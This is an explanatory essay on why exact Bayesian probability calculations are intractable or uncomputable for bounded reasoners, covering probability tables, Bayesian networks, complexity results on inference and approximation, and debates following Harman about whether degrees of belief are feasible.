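# Why exact probability is hard to compute, and what this means for the ideal Bayesian agent

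## What an ideal Bayesian agent must store and compute

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies the rules those degrees should obey. Its core ideas go back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and statisticians, economists and computer scientists now use the same mathematics. The ideal Bayesian agent is an imagined reasoner whose degrees of belief always obey the axioms of probability. It revises them on new evidence by a single rule called conditionalisation and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, all without using any time or memory. Every real reasoner, human or machine, is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing steps. Logicians and computer scientists have proved that some of the ideal agent's calculations would take a bounded reasoner impossibly long, and that no program could carry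 out others.

### Four states and one update

A fruit grower wonders whether there will be frost tonight and has not yet heard whether the weather service has issued a warning. Two yes-or-no propositions, frost and warning, combine into four fully specified possibilities, called states, exactly one of which is actual. The set of all four is the state space. The middle column below shows a possible prior, meaning the probabilities the grower assigns to the states before the evidence comes in.

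| State | Prior | After hearing a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, warning | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Frost, no warning | 0.05 | 0 |
| No frost, warning | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| No frost, no warning | 0.70 | 0 |

An event is a set of states. "Frost" is the event that contains the first two rows, and its prior probability is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Four states give sixteen events, but the grower doesn't need to store each event's probability separately, because it can be found by adding up the probabilities of the rows in that event.

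Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the probability axioms: no event has a negative probability, the whole state space has probability 1, and the probability of a union of finitely many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities (finite additivity). A well-known argument for coherence uses betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with someone who believes a proposition to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30. If she buys bets at prices that match her confidence, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the proposition is true.

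Now the grower hears a warning. Under conditionalisation, the new probability of an event A on learning E is the old probability of A given E:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

To update the table, the agent sets the probability of every state that the evidence rules out to zero and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The warning had probability 0.25, so the factor is 4, and 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.60 and 0.40. Their ratio stays at three to two because the warning is certain in both states and so favours neither.

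The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that covering the trees lowers utility by 30 and protects them fully, while frost on uncovered trees lowers it by 100. Covering them then has an expected utility of −30 whatever the weather. Leaving them uncovered has an expected utility of −20 before the warning (−100 × 0.20) and −60 after it (−100 × 0.60), so the ideal agent covers them only after the warning.

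### Why the table grows

An agent that stores only a probability for each of two propositions usually cannot work out the probability that both are true. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of one proposition with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6. The axioms allow their conjunction any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. If the grower's probability is 0.20 for frost and 0.25 for a warning, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so the probability of frost after a warning can be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. The grower should cover the trees if that probability is above 0.30, so the two numbers alone do not determine whether to cover them.

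In general, the agent needs a probability for each state. With n logically independent propositions there are 2^n states, so each added proposition doubles the number. (The table needs only 2^n − 1 entries, because the probabilities sum to 1.) The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical robot with opinions about just 50 propositions. It has to store both a probability and a utility for each of 1,125,899,906,842,624 states. A machine that revised a billion probabilities a second would take about thirteen days to finish one update.

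Fifty propositions is very few. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, Pollock gives 300 as a low estimate of the number of variables relevant to a robot exploring Mars. A camera with a ten-by-ten grid of three-colour pixels would supply that many by itself. Three hundred yes-or-no propositions yield 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. Pollock cites an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe. That estimate is rough, but even a large error would matter little, because another hundred propositions would multiply the number of states by about 10^30. Although the state space is finite, no physical memory could hold a table of it.

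The argument rules out a table with a separate entry for each state, but not a shorter description of the same probabilities. If the 300 propositions are all independent of one another, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so 300 numbers determine all 2^300 probabilities. Similarly, if the robot's uncertainty about its distance from a charging station follows a bell curve, two numbers (the mean and the variance) specify it, however finely the distances are divided. These shorter descriptions restrict what the agent can believe. A grower who treated frost and warnings as independent would have a smaller table but would learn nothing about frost from a warning.

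### An infinite state space that causes no trouble

A probability distribution over infinitely many states can be easy to store and update if a short rule describes it. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and state n is that this happens on toss n, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. The rule "state n has probability 1/2^n" takes up less room than the grower's table. An agent who learns that the first ten tosses all landed tails rules out the first ten states and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 2^10, which gives the same sequence starting at toss eleven.

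What is the probability that the first head comes on an even-numbered toss? The natural answer is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3. That sum has infinitely many terms, and finite additivity covers only finite ones. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite list of events that exclude one another:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or ...) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + ...

In this example, the weaker rule gives the same answer. By adding up longer and longer finite stretches, the agent can establish that the even tosses have a probability of at least 1/3 and the odd tosses at least 2/3. Since the two must sum to 1, the probabilities are exactly 1/3 and 2/3. The rules give different answers only when the probabilities of the single states add up to less than 1, as in a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, and philosophers disagree about which rule a rational agent must follow in such cases.

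### Three obstacles

The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard the ideal agent's task is. Three things can go wrong, and fixing one may not help with another.

One obstacle is that the agent's beliefs may be impossible to write down. The table for 300 arbitrary propositions is finite but too long for any memory. With infinitely many states there may be no finite description at all, and the same problem can arise even for a single probability. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses the standard definition, under which a real number r is computable if a single program, given any n, outputs a fraction within 1/2^n of r and then stops. The number π is computable because, although its decimals never end, a program can produce as many as anyone asks for. Most real numbers are not computable, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list and the real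 numbers cannot. If an agent's probability for rain were one of these uncomputable numbers, no program could approximate it to every requested accuracy.

The second obstacle is that sometimes no program can compute the answer, even when the beliefs fit on one line. In the coin example, the first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let H be the event that the first head comes on a toss whose number belongs to a program that eventually stops. The probability of H is the sum of 1/2^n over all such numbers n. In binary, its nth digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever, so a program that could compute this probability to any desired accuracy could also determine which programs stop. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

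The problem here comes from the event H, not from the distribution. Lopez-Wild counts a distribution on a countable state space as computable if it gives a computable probability to every event whose membership a program can decide. The coin's distribution meets this definition. For example, a program can decide whether a state belongs to the event "an even-numbered toss", and it can find that event's probability to within 1/2^20 by checking only the first twenty states, because all the later states together have a probability of 1/2^20.

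If there are finitely many states and their probabilities are fractions, this second obstacle disappears, because a program can always compute the answer by adding up the relevant rows. The third obstacle is that the program may take too long to be useful.

### Tractable, NP-hard and counting problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives as an example Euclid's method for checking whether two whole numbers share a factor. The method repeats division with remainder, and it needs at most about five times as many divisions as the numbers have digits. Two 400-digit numbers take no more than 2,000 divisions, whereas trying every possible factor would take something like 10^400.

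For many other problems, the only known methods that always work are essentially long searches. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. As is typical of these problems, finding the solution may take a painstaking search through the pieces, but anyone can check a finished puzzle at a glance. The standard mathematical example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from n yes-or-no propositions with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true. Checking one assignment of truth values is quick, but there are 2^n possible assignments.

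A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for solving it would yield a tractable method for satisfiability. (NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check.) One NP-hard problem is deciding whether a round trip through a list of cities can stay within a given distance. No one has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists, but no one has proved this.

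Probability brings in something further, which is counting. Take a formula with n propositions and give each of the 2^n states the same probability.

- Whether the formula has a probability above zero is the satisfiability problem again.
- What exactly its probability is depends on how many states make it true. Problems that ask for the number of solutions, where each solution is quick to check, form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P").
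- Whether its probability is above one half is a yes-or-no question about a majority of the states, and it is the standard example of the class PP, short for "probabilistic polynomial time".

Counting a formula's solutions and deciding whether its probability is above one half are both at least as hard as satisfiability. Knowing the number of solutions is enough to tell whether there are any. For the majority question, suppose we add a new proposition X that is true in half the states, whatever the formula's truth value. Then "the formula or X" has a probability above one half exactly when the formula has a probability above zero, that is, when it is satisfiable. An agent that could always tell whether a probability was above one half could therefore solve satisfiability too.

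### What a worst-case result means

These classifications concern the worst case. Computer scientists measure a method by the longest time it takes on any instance of a given size, so a few hard instances at each size are enough to make it count as slow. If the usual conjecture is right, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem. Many instances may still be easy. For example, some methods for satisfiability run quickly on large classes of formulas of practical interest.

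The formal distinction between tractable and intractable also doesn't always match what is practical to compute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a method that takes n^1000 steps counts as feasible, though nobody could run it except on the most trivial inputs. A method that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as infeasible, yet at n = 1,000,000 the formula equals only 2.

Measuring the average case instead of the worst case requires assumptions about which problems are likely to come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report that unless these assumptions are fairly specific, the worst case is often the more reliable measure. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings is badly placed to make such assumptions. It could instead approximate, and some approximation methods guarantee a limit on the error. For example, finding the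 smallest set of points that touches every line in a network is NP-hard, but a simple, fast method always finds a set at most twice that size. Whether a similar guarantee is possible for probabilities has to be settled problem by problem.

### A description or a standard

How much these difficulties undermine the ideal agent depends on whether it is meant as a descriptive model of what ordinary people believe and choose, or as a normative standard that they should perhaps try to approach. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this distinction and uses chess to show how inaccurate the descriptive model can be. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Ideal agents are certain of everything that follows logically from what they know, so two of them who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign,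 before the first move.

Still, the difficulty of the calculation does not by itself refute the descriptive use. The requirement to maximise expected utility concerns which act an agent chooses, not how the agent arrives at it. A grower who covers the trees at every warning out of habit makes the ideal choice without calculating. So a proof that the calculation is infeasible is strong evidence against the claim that people carry it out, but weaker evidence against the claim that, in familiar situations, they choose as if they had.

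One objection to using the ideal Bayesian agent as a norm is that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, though philosophers dispute whether an ideal standard has to respect that principle. More memory or a faster machine may bring a bounded reasoner closer to an answer that is slow to compute, but neither makes an uncomputable answer computable. Lopez-Wild argues that a requirement no computable agent could satisfy is not a norm for real agents.

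## Beliefs about thirty propositions: tables, networks and the cost of an exact answer

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman used the size of the probability table to argue that people cannot be reasoning with probabilities to any great extent, because they could not store enough of them. On his account, explicit belief is all-or-nothing, since a person either has a representation of a proposition in memory or doesn't. Harman accepted that people believe some things more strongly than others, but he suspected that a belief's strength was only a by-product of how much else they would have to revise to give it up.

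To conditionalise on E, an agent must already have a probability for E and, for each proposition P that it wants to update, one for "P and E". Since the agent doesn't know which evidence will turn up, it must prepare for many possibilities. Ten pieces of evidence, each either true or false, can come in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and for every proposition it might want to update, the agent must store a probability for that proposition together with each combination. Harman called this a combinatorial explosion.

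Ten separate probabilities, one for P given each piece of evidence, would not be enough. Pollock points out that even if we know the probabilities of P given Q and of P given R, the axioms allow the probability of P given both to be anything from 0 to 1. Positive results on two unrelated tests for a rare disease should presumably count for more than one, but that doesn't follow from the axioms.

An agent with opinions about thirty propositions in all needs 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers for a full table. A person filling in one number every second, without sleeping, would need 34 years to finish. At eight bytes per number, the table takes up about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A table for sixty propositions would take up about nine billion gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold.

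### Making up the numbers on demand

One reply to Harman is that the agent need not prepare for evidence before it arrives. *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?* (Staffel 2012) gives the example of a Formula 1 viewer who is 80% confident that Jenson Button will finish second. The viewer then hears that Button is short of fuel and must slow down, and their confidence drops to 5%. The viewer is unlikely to have stored a probability for Button finishing second given a fuel shortage in round 34, along with similar numbers for every other driver and mishap. More likely, they worked the number out on the spot from general knowledge about racing. Staffel adds that people may use shortcuts that only roughly match conditionalisation.

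This removes most of the storage problem. But if an agent makes up its probabilities one at a time, they may not fit together, and a clash can be hard to spot. Suppose someone thinks about what three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Carl, will do with their fruit trees tonight, and gives probability 0.8 to each of these propositions:

- Ann and Ben will make different choices about covering their trees.
- Ben and Carl will make different choices.
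- Ann and Carl will make different choices.

These three probabilities are incoherent together, although any two of them are coherent. With only two options, cover or don't cover, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the probabilities can add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.4.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou studied the general problem in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988). Given a list of propositions built with "or" and "not", and a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether any probability distribution over the states matches the list. They proved that this is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a "yes" answer always has a short proof. It is NP-hard because satisfiability is the special case in which every probability is 1, where the question is just whether all the propositions can be true together. A "yes" answer has a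 short proof because, by a fact about linear equations, if any distribution matches a list of m probabilities, then some distribution that uses at most m + 1 states also matches it, and a checker can go through those few states quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even when no proposition has more than two parts, as in "A or not B", although satisfiability for such propositions is tractable.

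An agent that assigns probabilities as it needs them therefore has no fast general way to check that they are coherent, unless NP-hard problems turn out to have fast algorithms. It would help if the agent used numbers that are guaranteed to be coherent.

### Storing a billion probabilities in 240 numbers

Bayesian networks have this property. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, used them to reply that an agent can hold a full set of probabilities without storing each one, because most propositions bear on one another only indirectly. In his example, his beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through the proposition that the newspaper he buys there is a real copy of *The New York Times*. Once the probability of that proposition is fixed, he can ignore his other beliefs about the store when he thinks about East Asia.

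A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each proposition and arrows from some propositions to others. The arrows never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Each proposition has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' truth values.

The fruit grower from the earlier example wonders about frost and about a warning from the weather service. Suppose there is also a neighbour who listens to the forecast and often covers the trees after a warning. The diagram is a chain from frost to warning to neighbour, and it needs five numbers.

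| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| Frost | 0.20 |
| Warning, given frost | 0.75 |
| Warning, given no frost | 0.125 |
| Neighbour covers trees, given a warning | 0.90 |
| Neighbour covers trees, given no warning | 0.20 |

The first three numbers reproduce the grower's original four-state table. For instance, the probability of frost and a warning is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The warning comes before the frost, so the arrow from frost to warning doesn't mean that the frost causes the warning. A causal diagram would start with an additional node for the cold air that causes both.

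To find the probability of any complete state, the agent multiplies one number from each table:

P(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × ... × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If every proposition had all the earlier ones as parents, this formula would hold for any probabilities. Using a network means assuming that the agent can leave most of them out, because once the truth values of a proposition's parents are known, the other earlier propositions do not change its probability. Any numbers between 0 and 1 in the tables then give a coherent set of beliefs.

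Suppose the grower hasn't heard the forecast but sees the neighbour covering the trees. The probability that the neighbour covers them is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.375. The probability that the neighbour covers them and there is frost is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.145. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of frost of about 0.39. That is above the 0.30 at which covering the trees becomes worthwhile, so the grower should cover the trees too. If the grower then hears the warning, the probability of frost rises to 0.60, the same as if the grower hadn't seen the neighbour.

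With three propositions, the network needs five numbers instead of seven. With thirty propositions, each with at most three parents, no table has more than 2^3 = 8 entries, so the whole network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers instead of 1,073,741,823. The exact maximum is 223, because the first three propositions in the order have fewer than three earlier ones to serve as parents. For three hundred propositions with the same limit on parents, the network needs at most 2,400 numbers. Harman's explosion returns only if the number of parents grows with the size of the network. If every proposition bears directly on every other, the network needs 2^n − 1 numbers, as many as a full table. Millgram accepts that Harman would be right about an agent with beliefs like that.

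### Where the independence comes from

Millgram says that people's beliefs are not usually so densely connected. He may well be right, but whoever builds a network also has to choose the correct arrows to leave out, and the probability axioms don't help with that. Pollock observes that people in applied work routinely, and often apologetically, treat propositions as independent just because they see no connection between them. He thinks this is a reasonable default, which later evidence can overturn, but that it needs a justification the axioms cannot provide.

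Even so, Pollock doubts that networks would be enough, and he uses a puzzle to explain why. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which is worth $100. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a dry block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player may make up to 300 pushes in total, and may pay $1 at any point to look at the table. Most people quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once and never look, but most of the planning programs Pollock surveyed could not represent the problem. He traces this to the number of probabilities involved. For each of the 2^300 sets of blocks that might still be on the table, there is a separate probability that a given block will remain there after a push, and none of these probabilities follows from the others. He concludes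 that a network for the puzzle would be impossibly large.

The example seems weaker than he suggests. People who solve the puzzle take for granted that one block's grease has no effect on how the arm handles another block. With that assumption, 300 copies of one small network hold everything the player needs. The puzzle does show how much the assumption simplifies the problem, since the player would otherwise have to settle 2^300 separate numbers.

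*The structure of epistemic probabilities* (Climenhaga 2019) argues that the basic probabilities are those of simple propositions given whatever might directly explain them, and that these are also the ones we are best placed to know. Some of the resistance to networks may come from the opposite idea, that the probabilities of complete states are the real beliefs and everything else is a summary of them. In Climenhaga's example, a coin toss has selected one of two urns, the first with one black ball and two white, the second with two black and one white, and someone draws a ball. We find the probability of "first urn and black ball" by multiplying 1/2 for the urn by 1/3 for a black ball from it, which gives 1/6. If Climenhaga is right, the thirty-proposition agent starts with at most 240 probabilities and can work out the billion in the table from them.

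### Turning a formula into a network

The network's 240 numbers determine every probability that the table does, but computing one of those probabilities may still require adding up an enormous number of states. Computer scientists translate logical formulas into networks to prove that no method avoids this in general.

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use a formula with four propositions, W, X, Y and Z, and three clauses:

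(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

The network for this formula has three layers. In the top layer, each of the four propositions has no parents and is true with probability 1/2. The middle layer has one node per clause. Its parents are the three propositions in the clause, and its table has a one for each combination of their truth values that makes the clause true and a zero for each that makes it false. The bottom layer is a single output node, which is true exactly when all three clauses are. The network has eight nodes, and their tables contain 36 numbers in total.

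Each of the sixteen ways the coins can land has probability 1/16, so the probability that the output is true is the fraction of those sixteen that make the formula true. If X is true, every clause is true, so all eight ways with X true satisfy the formula. If X is false, exactly one of Y and Z must be true. With Y true and Z false, W can be true or false, which adds two ways. With Y false and Z true, W must be true, which adds one. In total, eleven of the sixteen satisfy the formula, so the output has probability 11/16 of being true.

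The same recipe works for any formula of this type. If the output node depended directly on every clause, its table would double in size with each added clause, so the construction joins the clauses two at a time through intermediate "and" nodes, and no node has more than three parents. A formula with 100 propositions and 400 clauses becomes a network of 899 nodes, specified by fewer than 5,000 numbers. Of the roughly 10^30 possible assignments, the fraction that make the formula true is the network's output probability. A fast method for finding that probability would therefore also count the satisfying assignments quickly.

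### Cooper's theorem and Roth's

Cooper used essentially this translation in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The output has a probability above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an inference method that was tractable for every network would make satisfiability tractable too.

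Cooper's theorem understates the difficulty because it relies only on the difference between a zero and a nonzero probability. Dan Roth, in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), proved that computing the exact probability is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are quick to check, and no harder, apart from a scaling factor that turns the probability into a whole number. Kwisthout (2007) lists the yes-or-no problem of whether a probability is above a given threshold as complete for PP, the class whose standard example is whether a majority of assignments make a formula true. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, uses that majority problem to show that picking the best action after a signal can be just as hard.

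Exact inference can be hard even in very simple networks. *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout and de Campos, describes networks with just two layers. The top layer consists of fair coins, and each node below is true when at least one of two coins lands heads. Even with no evidence to update on, deciding whether the probability that all the lower nodes are true exceeds a given threshold is PP-hard, provided that the threshold can be set anywhere. The problem is easy if the threshold is fixed at one half. A method that always answered quickly for any threshold could find the exact probability by trying one threshold after another, and so count the solutions of the corresponding formula, a problem that is #P-complete even for formulas this simple. These formulas contain no "not", so making every proposition true satisfies them, and the difficulty lies entirely in counting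 the other solutions.

Asking only for the single most probable state given the evidence, instead of for probabilities, doesn't avoid the difficulty. A doctor might ask for this when looking for the likeliest complete explanation of a patient's symptoms. Shimony (1994) proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that this problem is NP-hard, even under various restrictions on the shape of the network. If the doctor wants the likeliest values of only some propositions and has to average over the rest, the problem is harder still on standard assumptions, because it combines a search through candidates with a counting problem for each one.

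These are all worst-case results about what happens as networks grow. They don't show that a network of thirty propositions is hard to compute, since a computer can run through its billion or so states in seconds.

### How far a network is from a tree

Exact probabilities are easy to compute in many large networks, and a measure called treewidth largely explains which ones. In the grower's chain, for example, the grower can find the probability that the neighbour covers the trees by first summing over frost, which gives a warning a probability of 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25. Frost is then no longer needed, and one more line of arithmetic gives the answer, 0.375. A chain of thirty propositions takes 29 such steps, whereas the full table would require a sum over 2^29 states, about half a billion.

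The same trick, called variable elimination, works on any network, but the steps can take longer. First, we draw a line between every two parents of the same proposition and ignore the directions of the arrows. Then we remove the propositions one at a time. The remaining neighbours of a removed proposition may have depended on one another through it, so we draw lines between all of them. Removing a proposition with w neighbours means filling in a table with 2^w rows, one for each combination of their truth values. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours a proposition has when we remove it, using the order that makes this largest number as small as possible.

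A chain or a tree has treewidth 1, because one can always remove a proposition at the end of a branch, which has a single neighbour. A ring has treewidth 2. A square grid with 30 rows and 30 columns has treewidth 30. The number of steps is roughly the number of propositions times 2^(treewidth + 1), so if the treewidth stays below some fixed limit, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A network of ten thousand propositions and treewidth 5 takes less than a million steps. The 900 propositions of the grid would need tables with about a billion rows. (Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, though simple rules of thumb often find a good one.)

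At eight bytes per entry, a table over 30 neighbours and the proposition being removed takes up about 17 gigabytes, and each further neighbour doubles that. Somewhere between treewidth 30 and 40, exact calculation by this method needs more memory than even a large machine has, however few propositions there are.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no method can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, a conjecture somewhat stronger than the usual one, states roughly that every method for satisfiability with three-part clauses needs, in the worst case, a number of steps exponential in the number of propositions.

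The theorem concerns methods that have to accept arbitrary numbers in the tables, and particular numbers can make inference easy even in a network with large treewidth. For example, each clause of a formula might require an even number of its propositions to be true. The resulting network may have a very large treewidth, but the clauses amount to linear equations, and school algebra is enough to count their solutions. Small treewidth therefore guarantees fast inference, but inference can also be fast in a network with large treewidth if it has some other structure that a method can exploit.

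### Sampling

An agent that cannot feasibly compute an exact answer might settle for an estimate. How much this helps depends on what it is estimating and what counts as close.

| | Within a fixed distance, such as 0.01 | Within a fixed ratio, such as a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no evidence | Fast, by sampling | NP-hard |
| Probability given evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the easy case, we first choose a truth value at random for each proposition that has no parents, using the probability in its table. We then follow the arrows and choose a value for each remaining proposition, using the row of its table that matches its parents' values. In the grower's network, we make frost true one time in five. If frost is true, we make a warning true three times in four. One pass through the network produces one complete state, and the chance of producing any given state equals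 that state's probability. To estimate the probability of an event, we make many passes and take the fraction in which the event occurs.

A result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how many passes this takes. To be within 0.01 of the true probability with at least 95% confidence, it is enough to make

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

draws, or about 18,500. The number of states appears nowhere in the formula. The same 18,500 draws are enough for thirty propositions and for three hundred, although each draw takes ten times as long in the larger network. Greater accuracy is expensive, since an error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws.

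This doesn't conflict with Cooper's theorem. In a network built from a formula with 100 propositions and a single solution, the output is true with probability 2^−100. Sampling will almost certainly estimate this probability as zero, which is well within 0.01 of the truth but doesn't show whether the formula has a solution. An estimate within a fixed ratio would show this, because an estimate that is correct to within a factor of 2 can be zero only if the true probability is zero. So estimating within a fixed ratio is NP-hard, by the same argument as exact inference. Roth proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the allowed ratio grows with the size n of the network, as 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero.

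Whether an agent needs the ratio depends on what is at stake. An error of 0.01 is rarely serious for a grower comparing the probability of frost with 0.30. But an engineer who wants to know whether a dam's probability of failure is one in a million or one in a thousand learns little from an estimate of "below 0.01".

Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, on reasonable assumptions, a program can sample quickly from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot compute quickly. The formula networks are a simple example, because one pass down the arrows gives a valid sample even when the probability of the output is hard to find. A reasoner that only needs typical examples of what might happen may therefore not need to compute the probabilities, and some psychologists think people manage this way.

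### When the evidence is rare

An agent that conditionalises needs probabilities given evidence. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws complete states as before, discards those in which the evidence is false, and uses the rest. If the grower sees the neighbour covering the trees, which has a probability of 0.375, the method keeps three draws in eight on average. Keeping 18,445 of them takes about 49,000 draws.

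The trouble starts when the evidence is improbable. If its probability is 2^−n, only one draw in 2^n survives on average.

- With n = 10, keeping 18,445 draws takes about 19 million.
- With n = 30, it takes about 2 × 10^13. At a million draws a second, that is more than seven months.
- With n = 50, it takes about 2 × 10^19, or more than 600,000 years.

Evidence this improbable is common. If an agent makes thirty independent observations, each with two equally likely outcomes, any particular set of results has probability 2^−30. The probability of the agent's total evidence falls as it observes more, so rejection sampling works worst for agents with the most evidence.

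Likelihood weighting is a better method. It fixes the evidence as true, samples everything else, and weights each draw by the probability of the evidence in that draw, so it never discards a draw for contradicting the evidence. In the grower's case, a draw with a warning gets weight 0.90 and a draw without one gets 0.20. No draw has more than 4.5 times the weight of another, so the estimate converges quickly. In the formula networks, though, a draw gets weight 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the method is no better than rejection.

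Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that no cleverer method can fix this in general. A fast method that could estimate any probability given evidence, with a guaranteed error of less than 0.5, could also be used to solve formulas. In the formula with eleven solutions, the probability of X is 8/11 given the evidence that the output is true. If the method's estimate is above 0.5, we set X to true, and otherwise to false. We then estimate the probability of Y given the evidence and the chosen value of X, and continue until every proposition has a value.

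The estimates may be very inaccurate, but they cannot lead the procedure to a dead end. For instance, if X is already set to false and Y to true, no solution has Z true, so the correct probability of Z is 0. The estimate must then be below 0.5, so the procedure correctly sets Z to false. If both values lead to solutions, the procedure can pick either. If the formula has a solution, the procedure finds one, so if the final assignment fails the check, the formula has none.

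An agent that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. For probabilities given evidence, any better guarantee is NP-hard to provide. Randomisation hardly helps, because a fast randomised method that gave such a guarantee with high confidence would lead to a fast randomised method for satisfiability, which most computer scientists also think impossible.

The proof depends on tables full of zeros and ones. In *An optimal approximation algorithm for Bayesian-inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby themselves pointed out that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extreme values, they gave a variant of likelihood weighting that is provably fast when there are only a few pieces of evidence. An earlier scheme, in Chavez and Cooper's *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on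 Bayesian belief networks* (1990), uses the network's structure and numbers to tell the user before it starts the longest it could run. The later theorem implies that this limit must sometimes be enormous.

### Whether all-or-nothing beliefs are any cheaper

Greco (2025) writes in *Humility and Complexity* that Cooper's proof arguably vindicated Harman, whose own argument had been fairly informal. The proof does vindicate the narrow claim that no bounded reasoner can exactly update every large body of probabilities. Harman's stronger conclusion, that people should therefore reason with all-or-nothing beliefs, follows only if such beliefs are easier to manage than probabilities.

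There is little reason to think that all-or-nothing beliefs would be easier to compute with. Checking that a large set of them is consistent is the satisfiability problem. Harman asked people to avoid only immediate and recognised inconsistencies, but he also wanted them to revise their beliefs to make the whole more coherent, in the everyday sense that the beliefs support and explain one another. Millgram asks what it would take to measure that. One natural way is to treat beliefs as points in a network, give each line of support some chance of failing, and ask how reliably one belief supports another through all the paths between them. This is the network reliability problem, which is #P-hard. Harman never defined coherence precisely, so a definition that is easier to compute might exist, though Millgram doubts it. Settling for an approximation wouldn't favour all-or-nothing belief, because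 an advocate of probabilities could do the same.

Greco makes a related point with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to get its spare battery out of a room that also contains a time bomb. It starts to deduce the consequences of pulling out the wagon that holds the battery, and the bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that this won't change the colour of the walls. The robot doesn't use probabilities, but it struggles to pick out the few consequences that matter, which any reasoner with many beliefs has to do.

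Greco proposes that an agent should first pick a small set of possibilities relevant to the problem and only then apply probabilities to them. With ten propositions instead of thirty, the table needs 1,023 numbers, and exact updating is easy whatever the treewidth. But the agent treats the possibilities it has left out as if they had probability zero, which conditionalisation can never raise. If one of them is true, the agent has to notice that something is wrong and start again with a different set. Greco accepts this, and also accepts that an open-minded agent then differs from a dogmatic one mostly in how it chooses the set, a step that is hard to formalise.

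## Choosing after a single signal

An agent that follows Greco's proposal and considers only two possibilities needs to store almost nothing. To update, it only has to compare how probable the evidence is under each. Liu studies the case where the agent knows how the evidence came about but doesn't have those two probabilities.

Suppose an investor reads a company's annual report and must decide whether to buy its shares. She may know a lot about how such reports are produced. The firm's condition affects its accounts, managers choose what to disclose, and auditors check the result. But she does not have a table of likelihoods, which would give the probability that a sound firm would produce this exact report and the probability that a weak one would.

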